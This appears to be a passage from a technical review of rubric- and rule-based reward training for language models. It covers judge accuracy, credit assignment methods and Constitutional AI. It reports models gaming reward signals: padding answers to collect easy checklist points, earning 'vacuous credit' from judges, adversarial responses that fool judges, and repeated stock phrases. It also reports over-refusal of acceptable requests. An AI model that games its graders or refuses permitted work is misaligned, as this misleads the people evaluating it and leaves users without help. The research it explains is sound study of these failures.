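| With human feedback on safety | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
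| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human feedback was the safest, but it refused 15% of acceptable requests. The rule-based model was slightly less safe but refused only 3%. Its safety lead over the helpfulness-only model was small compared with the margin of error. The difference was clearer on unsafe requests from real conversations, where three automated checks rated 95% to 96% of the rule-based model's responses safe, compared with 69% to 86% for the helpfulness-only model.

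The first version of the human-feedback model refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of bad refusals in the reward model's training data. Only a third of the comparisons for acceptable requests included a refusal marked as bad, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one in the data. Although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, this imbalance made it score refusals almost as high as answers. The researchers added bad refusals and retrained the model, and the 91.7 comes from the corrected version. Rule-based rewards avoid the problem because they penalize a needless refusal whenever the model produces one during training.

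The annotators worked from detailed policies too, so vague instructions don't explain the 5.4-point gap. But the methods also differ in where their example responses came from and in whether the rules first pass through a learned reward model. The gap therefore doesn't measure the value of rule-level labels alone.

### A checklist for each question

A fixed list suits refusals, which should all look much the same, but what makes a medical answer good depends on the question. Much of the work since 2025 has therefore used a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria, often written for a single prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The average rubric has 7.5 criteria. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the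 rubric gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending a safe initial dose, and four for explaining why the first dose should correct the problem only partially.

The researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge checks the criteria one by one:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. In their experiments, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose the caveat and accuracy are essential for the ibuprofen reply, a respectful tone is important and brevity is optional. A reply that lacks only the caveat then scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

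Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training with a judge that had no checklist. Explicit aggregation also improved on the starting model, but the researchers call it "brittle" because the weights are hard to tune. A generic checklist used for every question did worse than either method because it missed what mattered in each case.

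This result complicates the case for judging rules separately. A rating of 6 out of 10 is still a single overall label. It is better informed than a thumbs-down because the judge has read the rules, but it doesn't show which rule the response failed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a response that contains the required answer but not the required reasoning. Separate verdicts would record that the response met the first requirement and failed the second, which an overall preference doesn't show.

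A newer comparison helps explain why the single rating can work better. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model both ways and tested it on the most difficult HealthBench conversations (HealthBench Hard) and on conversations written by physicians (HealthBench Professional). The length-adjusted scores penalize long answers.

| Measure | Explicit (one by one) | Implicit (single rating) |
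|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, length-adjusted | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Desirable criteria met at the end of training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation produced higher raw scores, but its answers grew to about twice the length. The researchers tentatively suggest that it keeps rewarding the model for each additional criterion, whereas a judge giving one rating stops raising it once further details don't change the overall impression. They chose implicit aggregation for their final model.

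*From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports that the method of combining criterion scores hardly matters, and that better weights added only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy with one judge. This only appears to contradict the point above, because every method compared used separate verdicts and the judges were grading finished responses. No model was learning to exploit the formula, for example by making up for a missed critical criterion with several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes that weakness.

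### Rules missing from the list

Sparrow's general rule revealed gaps in the specific rules, which the researchers had never meant to be a complete list. At least 19 of the dialogues that probed the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues give the total number of probing dialogues as 566 when they report this finding, although they describe collecting only 540. The share is about 3.5% either way. All the new harms involved misinformation or hazardous information. A freer search might have found more, because the instructions listed the specific rules as examples of harm and may have steered raters toward harms the researchers already knew about.

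If a user rejects an ibuprofen reply for a reason that isn't on the list, all four labels can correctly show that the reply followed the rules. A thumbs-down on a reply with four passing labels is still useful to the developer, because it may mean a rule is missing. It could also be a stray click, or one of the labels could be wrong.

If a rule is missing from the list, training can produce a model that breaks it. The answers in Heo and colleagues' experiment got longer, as one would expect when a checklist rewards coverage and doesn't penalize length enough. A developer who left the fourth ibuprofen rule off the list could expect more caveats, fewer false claims and very long replies.

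The simplest response is to keep a general question alongside the specific ones. Glaese and colleagues suggest using the general harm rule as a catch-all that helps find new rules, and Mu and colleagues keep a holistic helpfulness score for qualities that are hard to define. This makes the system more complete, but it brings back the original ambiguity for every fault that only the general question covers. Raters also agreed less on the general question than on the specific ones.

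Writing a new list for each prompt fills some of the gaps if the writer knows what a good answer contains. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people and 32.0% for rubrics that a language model wrote without reference answers. Including criteria beyond the essential ones also helped. In another experiment, leaving them out lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%.

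A list of rules can also grow too long to use. Glaese and colleagues doubt that a person can keep more than a handful of rules in mind, and they expect their reward model would need redesigning to handle hundreds. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, therefore built a pool of 100 safety rules and trained a model to choose five for each pair of responses. It favors rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differ most. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting preferences led a public safety leaderboard in January 2025.

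The selection works well for ranking but less well for attribution. If two ibuprofen replies make the same false claim, the rule against false claims doesn't distinguish them, so it may not be among the five selected, even though both replies broke it. Li and colleagues also average the five scores and keep only which reply won, so their reward model's training data doesn't show which rule decided the comparison. The method can also only select rules that are already in the pool.

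### When the judge is wrong

Even a complete list is only as reliable as its labels. Mu and colleagues compared labels from judges of four sizes with their own. Average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest judge to 68%, 75% and finally 94% for the largest, which was similar in size to GPT-4. They had used the same labeled responses to tune the judge's instructions, so accuracy on new material may be lower.

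Accuracy also varied widely between propositions, which the averages don't show. The largest judge was 99% accurate on whether a response contained a disclaimer, 91% on whether it was judgmental, and 83% on whether it gave a complete and accurate answer. A similar judge would probably be good at noticing a missing dosage caveat, worse at recognizing condescension, and worst at catching a false claim. Larger judges weren't always more accurate. The second-smallest judge was 94% accurate on whether a response said it couldn't comply, while the second-largest was only 29% accurate.

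Small error rates add up when a developer needs every label to be right. If a judge is 94% accurate on each rule and its errors are independent, it labels all four ibuprofen rules correctly for about 78% of replies. With 23 rules, it labels all of them correctly for about 24% of replies.

A training reward is less sensitive to such errors, because it adds many verdicts together. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the errors are independent, average out to zero and have the same variance τ² for each criterion, the variance of the combined score is

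τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = (w₁ + … + w_k)² / (w₁² + … + w_k²)

The six positive criteria in the sodium bicarbonate rubric have weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 3. This gives an M_eff of 5.5, so the combined score has less than a fifth of the variance of a single verdict. But if the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, averaging six equally weighted criteria only reduces the variance to 58% of a single verdict's. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time, as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't help a developer find out whether one particular reply lacked a caveat.

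Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found a systematic error of this kind. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The reward rose during training, but the model's scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed. One cause was *vacuous credit*, the researchers' term for credit a judge gives for something the response doesn't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and a criterion requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

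To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that the judges had given credit. Another model, GPT-5.5, made two edited copies of each response. It removed everything needed to meet the criterion from one copy, and only generic statements irrelevant to the criterion from the other.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
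|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A reliable judge would withdraw nearly all the credit in the first case. These judges withdrew it only 18% and 30% of the time, and some of that was probably noise, since they also withdrew it 5% to 7% of the time when the required content was still there. Their verdicts therefore depended little on that content, though this doesn't mean that 70% to 82% of all credit is undeserved, because most of the original responses may have contained what the criterion required. A judge like this might accept "medicines affect everyone differently" as a dosage caveat and label the reply as following the rule it actually broke.

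Fan and Yoon's remedy requires evidence for each award. The judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

A response that scores 0.9 for seeming satisfactory but 0.1 for containing the required caveat gets at most 0.1 overall. The method also rewrites vague criteria between stages of training, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel and preserves the original requirement. It revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once.

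Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, this method raised three models' accuracy scores on HealthBench Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The smallest Qwen model gained 2.5 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered its score by 1.2 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain because a different training algorithm without these checks scored slightly higher than the full method on that model, and each configuration was run only once.

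Another remedy is to give the judge a source to check answers against. Bhattarai and colleagues show their judge the source passage for each question but withhold it from the model being trained. A judge with the ibuprofen leaflet could compare a stated dose with the printed one instead of relying on what it had learned. The leaflet wouldn't help it decide whether "even you can manage that" is condescending.

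## Once every rule has its own score, does training put the blame in the right place?

Even if a judge labels every rule correctly, training can discard much of the information in the labels. The usual procedure adds the labels up into one score and applies it to the whole reply, much as it would apply a thumbs-down.

### Four verdicts become one number

Developers who train on rubrics commonly use *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, often eight. A judge scores each one, and the procedure subtracts the group's average score:

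Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Here Rᵢ is the score of reply i, R̄ is the average, and Aᵢ is the reply's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, but some later versions don't.

Training then adjusts the probability of each token in the reply. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the reply. Training tries to increase the average over all tokens of

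min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. If A is positive, training gains by raising a token's probability until it is 20% higher. If A is negative, it gains by lowering the probability until it is 20% lower. The ratio ρ differs from token to token, but A is the same for all of them. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer therefore gets no separate signal for each criterion.

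Suppose the developer gives the caveat and accuracy a weight of 0.4 each, and tone and brevity 0.1 each. The assistant writes four replies to the ibuprofen question, all polite and brief. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, show that the advantage splits exactly into one credit per criterion:

Aᵢⱼ = wⱼ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where wⱼ is the criterion's share of the total weight, zᵢⱼ is 1 if reply i meets it and 0 otherwise, and z̄ⱼ is the average of z over the group. Here are two possible groups:

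| Reply | Has a caveat | Free of false claims | Score | Caveat credit | Accuracy credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Group 1* | | | | | | |
| A | yes | no | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| B, C and D | no | yes | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| *Group 2* | | | | | | |
| A | yes | no | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| B and C | no | no | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | no | yes | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

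In group 1, the credits cancel and the model learns nothing, even though the judge correctly found a fault in every reply. In group 2, reply A has an advantage of +0.2, so training makes all its words more likely, including those in the false claim.

Some of this error averages out over many groups. A false claim always lowers a reply's score by 0.4, so if false claims and caveats occur independently, replies with false claims will have lower advantages on average, and training will gradually make false claims rarer. The model can therefore still learn with uniform credit, but each update is less reliable, so it needs more replies to learn the same thing.

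Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Imagine a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each token, in which someone has correctly assigned each criterion's credit to the tokens responsible for it. The average of each row equals that criterion's credit. GRPO in effect replaces every entry in a row with the row's average and then adds up the rows. If the credits sum to zero, every token gets zero. If a token's correct total has the opposite sign to the reply's advantage, training pushes that token in the wrong direction. The squared error per token, counted separately for each criterion, is

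Σⱼ Varₜ(C*ⱼₜ)

where C*ⱼₜ is the correct credit of token t for criterion j, and Varₜ is the variance across the reply's tokens. The loss is therefore greatest when a few words are responsible for a criterion and zero when every word is equally responsible.

### Moving the credit to the responsible words

The proof assumes that a correct assignment exists but doesn't show how to find it. Zhu and colleagues' method, CoCA, estimates that assignment by checking where a criterion changes the model's predictions.

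A frozen copy of the model processes the finished reply twice, once after the original question and once after the question plus an instruction to satisfy one criterion. At every position, it gives a probability for each possible next token. CoCA measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they are identical and has a fixed maximum. It then turns these differences dₜ into weights:

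ωₜ = T · exp(βdₜ) / Σᵤ exp(βdᵤ)

T is the number of tokens in the reply, and β controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the most affected tokens. The weights average 1, so multiplying a criterion's credit by them redistributes it among the tokens without changing its average or sign. Each token's advantage is the sum of its weighted credits. To save computation, CoCA computes these weights only for the two criteria with the largest credits in each reply and spreads the other credits evenly across the tokens.

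Take reply A from group 2 and treat each of its four sentences as a single token. Suppose that the caveat criterion changes the predictions by 0.45 at the caveat, the accuracy criterion changes them by 0.35 at the false claim, and every other difference is 0.05. With β = 5, the result is:

| Sentence | Correct credit | GRPO | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 200 to 400 mg." | 0 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| "Take it with food, and not if you have had an ulcer." | +1.20 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
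| "It works within seconds." | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| "I hope your back feels better." | 0 | +0.20 | +0.06 |

The false claim now becomes less likely and the caveat more likely. The same differences would also work for reply A in group 1, where the credits cancel under GRPO. The caveat would get +0.69 and the false claim −0.60.

The differences don't have to rank the tokens perfectly. Zhu and colleagues prove that CoCA puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than GRPO does if relevant tokens have a higher average difference than irrelevant ones and β isn't too large. Irrelevant tokens may still get some credit, however, and a weak difference could leave a false claim with a positive advantage.

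The method might also help with omissions, where no particular words are at fault. If the copy would have started a caveat after the dose when told to include one, its predictions would change most at that point. Negative credit there makes the words the assistant wrote instead less likely, which leaves more probability for a caveat.

CoCA uses the judge's verdict to set the direction of the update, and uses the change in predictions only to decide where the update applies. An alternative is *self-distillation*, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given the rubric. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the model's average score from 55.3 to 50.4, and that adding it to standard rubric training lowered the average from 60.3 to 56.7. The copy may write better replies overall, but its next-word predictions for a given reply don't depend on which criteria that reply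 met.

### How much CoCA helped

Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on about 18,000 medical questions and a second copy on about 18,000 science questions. The checklists had an average of 7.5 criteria. They compared CoCA with standard rubric training on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | Standard rubric training | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaR-Medicine | 54.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 |
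| HealthBench | 41.9 | 47.5 | 54.3 |
| LLMEval-Med | 51.1 | 55.4 | 61.8 |
| MedQA | 72.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| RaR-Science | 67.6 | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| ResearchQA | 50.7 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.7 | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| Average | 55.3 | 60.3 | 64.5 |

The average gain over standard training was 4.2 percentage points, with larger gains in medicine than in science. The same judge scored the training replies and the benchmarks, so the model might have just learned what that judge scores highly. But when another judge rescored the replies, CoCA still led by 3.4 points. The gain was similar for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (4.1 points) but much smaller for Olmo3-7B, from a different model family (1.3 points).

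The criterion-level results also favor CoCA. On the medical test, standard training corrected 36.7% of the criteria the model had failed before training, while CoCA corrected 46.3%. Of the criteria it had met before training, the model failed 10.8% after standard training and 8.6% after CoCA. In science, compared with standard training, CoCA raised the correction rate from 26.5% to 32.0% and lowered the rate of new failures from 9.5% to 7.6%. Even with CoCA, most of the original failures remained.

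Zhu and colleagues also found that in 54.6% of medical replies and 50.4% of science replies, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the reply's GRPO advantage. Standard training still raised the average by 5 points, so conflicts this common slow learning but don't stop it.

The best evidence that location matters comes from moving CoCA's credits to random positions in each reply. The average fell to 53.1, lower than before training, so concentrating credit on the wrong words is worse than spreading it evenly.

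Zhu and colleagues checked the locations by having GPT-6 Astra mark the relevant words in 1,000 pairs of criteria and replies. In 98.8% of the pairs, the criterion changed the predictions more on average at the marked words than elsewhere. The change was at least twice as large at the marked words in only 47.0% of the medical pairs and 61.6% of the science pairs, so CoCA usually finds the right area but still gives some credit to other words.

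The extra computation made each training step only 3.8% longer. On medical questions, CoCA took about 12 hours to pass the best validation score that standard training reached in 35 hours.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) instead trains a separate model to predict which tokens are relevant to a criterion. Some of the training examples are acceptable responses that a language model has minimally edited to break one rule. These resemble the matched examples that reduced over-refusal. The method then compares the tokens within each response, so a criterion to which every token is equally relevant adds nothing to the response's overall advantage. This suits excess length, which can't be traced to particular words.

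*Using Experience Twice* (2026) gives a token more credit if the rubric makes that token more likely and less credit if the rubric makes it less likely. Unlike CoCA, it doesn't multiply this adjustment by a separate verdict on each criterion. For multi-step agents, *DRACO* (2026) assigns credit to steps instead of tokens, and every token in a step gets the same amount.

### Making up for a serious failure with easy points

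CoCA changes where the credit goes but still adds up the scores for the criteria, so a reply can make up for a missing caveat by meeting easier criteria. If the ibuprofen checklist also gave 0.05 each for mentioning heat packs, stretching, sleep and other remedies, mentioning eight of them would earn as many points as the caveat.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the effect on medical answers. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of criteria, then scored it in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear instead of buried in text.

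| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

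The researchers also edited the original model's answers to see what the reward would encourage. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by replacing good advice with a list of names.

The proposed remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the reply meets all of them. In a weighted sum, three equally weighted criteria with a combined weight of 0.6 are worth 0.2 each, regardless of whether the reply meets the others. If they are grouped and independent, the expected value of meeting one is 0.6 times the probability that the reply meets the other two. That value is 0.49 if the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.05 if it meets one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds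 little until the model reliably meets the hard ones.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method, which also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as a statement that delaying urgent care fails the whole group, recovered slightly more. Every version remained far below the original model in appropriateness, partly because the groups' scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another. The researchers note that the original model achieved its high appropriateness with cautious answers that met few of the detailed requirements.

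One rating for the whole checklist worked about as well as the full method. This supports Heo and colleagues' choice of a single rating for their medical model.

Training on weighted sums also lowered appropriateness in science and everyday dialogue, but raised it in writing by 16 points.

These findings make part of CoCA's success harder to interpret, because HealthBench measures coverage and CoCA's medical answers became substantially longer than those from standard training. Its gains of 3.8 points on MedQA and 2.8 on GPQA-Diamond are better evidence of improvement, since both are multiple-choice exams in which extra remarks don't raise the score.

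### Putting a gate on the essential criteria

A developer can also make the essential criteria a condition for any credit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, the reward is the usual weighted sum.

They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three different sets of questions about images. Compared with a reward based only on the final answer, their method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first set, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the method also introduced the rubric and a more reliable way of checking it.

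If the caveat and accuracy are essential, every reply in both ibuprofen groups gets zero. The gate prevents training from reinforcing reply A's false claim, but the model also learns nothing from that reply's caveat. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes the same problem with rewards that require every criterion to hold, which give a weak model almost nothing to learn from.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a gate more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying short was easier, so the model learned that first and lost some accuracy. Reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. When they added the gate, giving the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on problems from the AIME competition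 rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria are meaningful only if another is met. An explanation of how to space out ibuprofen doses deserves little credit if the dose is wrong. A penalty for a missing dosage caveat shouldn't apply to a reply that gives no dose and refers the user to the leaflet. A weighted sum doesn't account for these conditions, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting error *false credit propagation*.

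Their method, GEAR, represents the conditions as a graph in which arrows lead from each condition (the parent) to the criteria that depend on it. The adjusted score of a criterion is

q = p × Π ( q_parent + (1 − q_parent) · λ )

where p is the judge's score for that criterion and the product runs over all its parents. The constant λ is the share of the credit that survives if a parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without its parent.

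Suppose the judge scores the explanation 0.9 and the dose 0.1, and the dose is a strong prerequisite for the explanation. A weighted sum counts the explanation as 0.9, a strict gate counts it as 0, and GEAR counts it as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each method and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
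|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Slightly more than half of the gain came from stating the conditions in the criteria, without changing the arithmetic. A developer could therefore start with a rule such as "if the reply gives a dose, it must include a caveat". The dependencies have to be real, since a graph with randomly rearranged arrows did slightly worse than a weighted sum on the medical benchmark.

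The strict gate did worst, probably because one mistaken verdict on a parent removes all the credit for the criteria below it. Grouped criteria did succeed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but there the judge read each group as a whole and gave one verdict, so errors in separate verdicts could not cancel credit in the same way. The studies also measured different things. Lv and colleagues' benchmarks score answers against rubrics, which can miss when answers become less appropriate. In their blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, however, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

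The graph may also contain errors. Two annotators checked 180 of its arrows and found 91.7% valid, but this check couldn't show how many dependencies were missing from the graph.

### Normalizing each score separately

The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation loses further information. Suppose two replies are graded on two criteria worth one point each. If the replies score 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they score 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better reply now meets both criteria.

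Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes the scores on each criterion before adding them. The advantages in the second case then become −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO also rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of criteria.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised the accuracy of its calls from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. When training simply omitted the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. In the math experiment with the gated length reward, GDPO raised AIME accuracy from GRPO's 53.3% to 57.7% and cut the share of answers over the limit from 29.2% to 12.3%.

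GDPO still gives every token in a reply the same advantage. In the second ibuprofen group, reply A's advantage remains positive, so training reinforces its false claim. GDPO doesn't help with the first group either, because the only reply with a caveat is also the only one with a false claim. The normalized scores on the two criteria are therefore exact opposites and sum to zero. Liu and colleagues present a similar three-reply case as one that GDPO resolves, but with equal weights the scores there cancel too.

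### If the verdict is wrong

All these methods depend on the judge's verdicts on individual rules, and a more precise method can make a wrong verdict more harmful. Suppose the judge misses the false claim in reply A of group 2. The accuracy credit changes from −0.1 to +0.2, and the reply's advantage under GRPO rises to +0.5. CoCA concentrates the mistaken credit on the words that the accuracy criterion affects most, so it gives the false claim an even higher advantage, +0.59, when training should have made that claim less likely.

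Yu and colleagues trained their judge to reduce such errors. It marked 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, and every criterion correctly in 87.3% of responses. The correct labels came from votes by several stronger models, so any errors those models share would not show up in these figures.

The judge was less reliable on responses designed to fool it. It gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of criteria for adversarial responses, and on 11.5% for responses that discussed the problem but never gave a final answer. These errors matter because a model in training can learn to repeat mistakes that earn credit. For criteria with a definite answer, such as a number or a date, Yu and colleagues have a language model extract the value from the response and a program compare it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. Removing the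 program's check raised the rate of undeserved credit for adversarial responses to 21.2%.

Correct verdicts aren't enough either, because GRPO learns about a rule only when replies in the same group differ on it. If the assistant omits the caveat 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight replies (0.95⁸ ≈ 66%) will contain no caveat. In those groups the caveat credit is zero for every reply, and neither CoCA nor GDPO can recover it. The features that never appeared in an approved reply had the same problem, since there was no contrasting example to learn from.

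## Does training on a written constitution avoid the problem?

Methods such as CoCA start from a verdict and work out which words led to it. A developer could instead write the rules down, have a language model apply them, and try to record the reason with each verdict. Anthropic calls such a list of principles a *constitution*. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used 16 principles about harmlessness to train a 52-billion-parameter assistant without any human labels for harm.

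### Where the reason is present and where it is lost

The method begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will comply with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the assistant to criticize its reply, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Next it rewrites the reply to remove the fault. The assistant goes through this critique and rewrite four times for each request, under a randomly drawn principle each time. A new model then learns from the requests and the rewritten replies.

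In the second stage, the new model writes two replies to each harmful request. A separate language model, the *feedback model*, receives both replies and one randomly drawn principle, and gives a probability that each reply is the better one. A single reward model is trained on about 183,000 of these comparisons, mixed with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Its score is the reward in reinforcement learning.

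| Step | Is the reason for the verdict present? |
|---|---|
| The assistant criticizes its reply | Yes, in words |
| It rewrites the reply | Only if the new reply explains itself |
| A new model learns from the rewritten replies | Only if those replies explain themselves, because the critiques are left out |
| The feedback model compares two replies | In part: the principle is known, but not the specific fault |
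| The reward model learns from all the verdicts | No |
| The assistant trains on the reward model's score | No |

An example with invented probabilities shows the loss at the reward model. Suppose the constitution consists of the four ibuprofen rules, and the feedback model compares two replies. Reply 1 is "Take 200 to 400 mg with food, but not if you have had an ulcer. It works within seconds." Reply 2 is "Take 400 mg."

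| Principle drawn | Probability that reply 1 is better |
|---|---|
| Attach a caveat to dosage advice | 0.95 |
| Make no false claims | 0.10 |
| Do not talk down to the user | 0.50 |
| Write no more than the question needs | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.475 |

The reward model is given the request, the replies and the probabilities, but not the principle. Its best prediction is therefore the average, which puts reply 2 ahead by a score of only ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1. This near tie hides two strong verdicts and the reasons for them. Bai and colleagues judged each pair only once, so their reward model averaged over many similar pairs instead of four verdicts on one pair. With enough varied pairs, it can still learn that missing caveats and false claims both make a reply worse, but its score for a particular reply doesn't show which fault lowered it.

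Recording which principle produced each verdict would not have helped a developer much with the original constitution, because many of its 16 principles were similar and dealt with harm in general. One principle was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A reply could fail that test because of its tone, a false claim or a missing caveat.

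The written critiques are also less informative than they look. Bai and colleagues found that even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. Asking for a rewrite without a critique made no noticeable difference in large models, although critiques did help small ones. A critique can therefore name a fault that had little to do with the improvement.

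In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Reasoning made larger models better at picking the right reply, but it also pushed their probabilities close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so even a good written argument reached the reward model only as a number in that range.

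### What the first constitution achieved

Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained on the constitution less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favored the constitution, because the people who labeled the older training data often rewarded evasion, whereas the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer the reply that engaged with the request when two replies were equally harmless.

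Training still credited the wrong behavior when it went on too long. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. These phrases presumably raised the reward model's score often enough that the assistant learned to repeat them everywhere, much as mentions of goblins later did in ChatGPT.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to improve the replies. A constitution has a practical advantage here, because the feedback model can apply the new wording to the whole dataset, whereas a developer who relies on human labels has to collect them again.

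### One broad principle or many specific ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how many principles a constitution needs by comparing a specific constitution with one based only on what is best for humanity. The specific one had four principles for each of five traits that an assistant might express in words: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and an insistence on its own identity. The general one had nine phrasings of the same idea, such as asking which reply is "less existentially risky for the human race".

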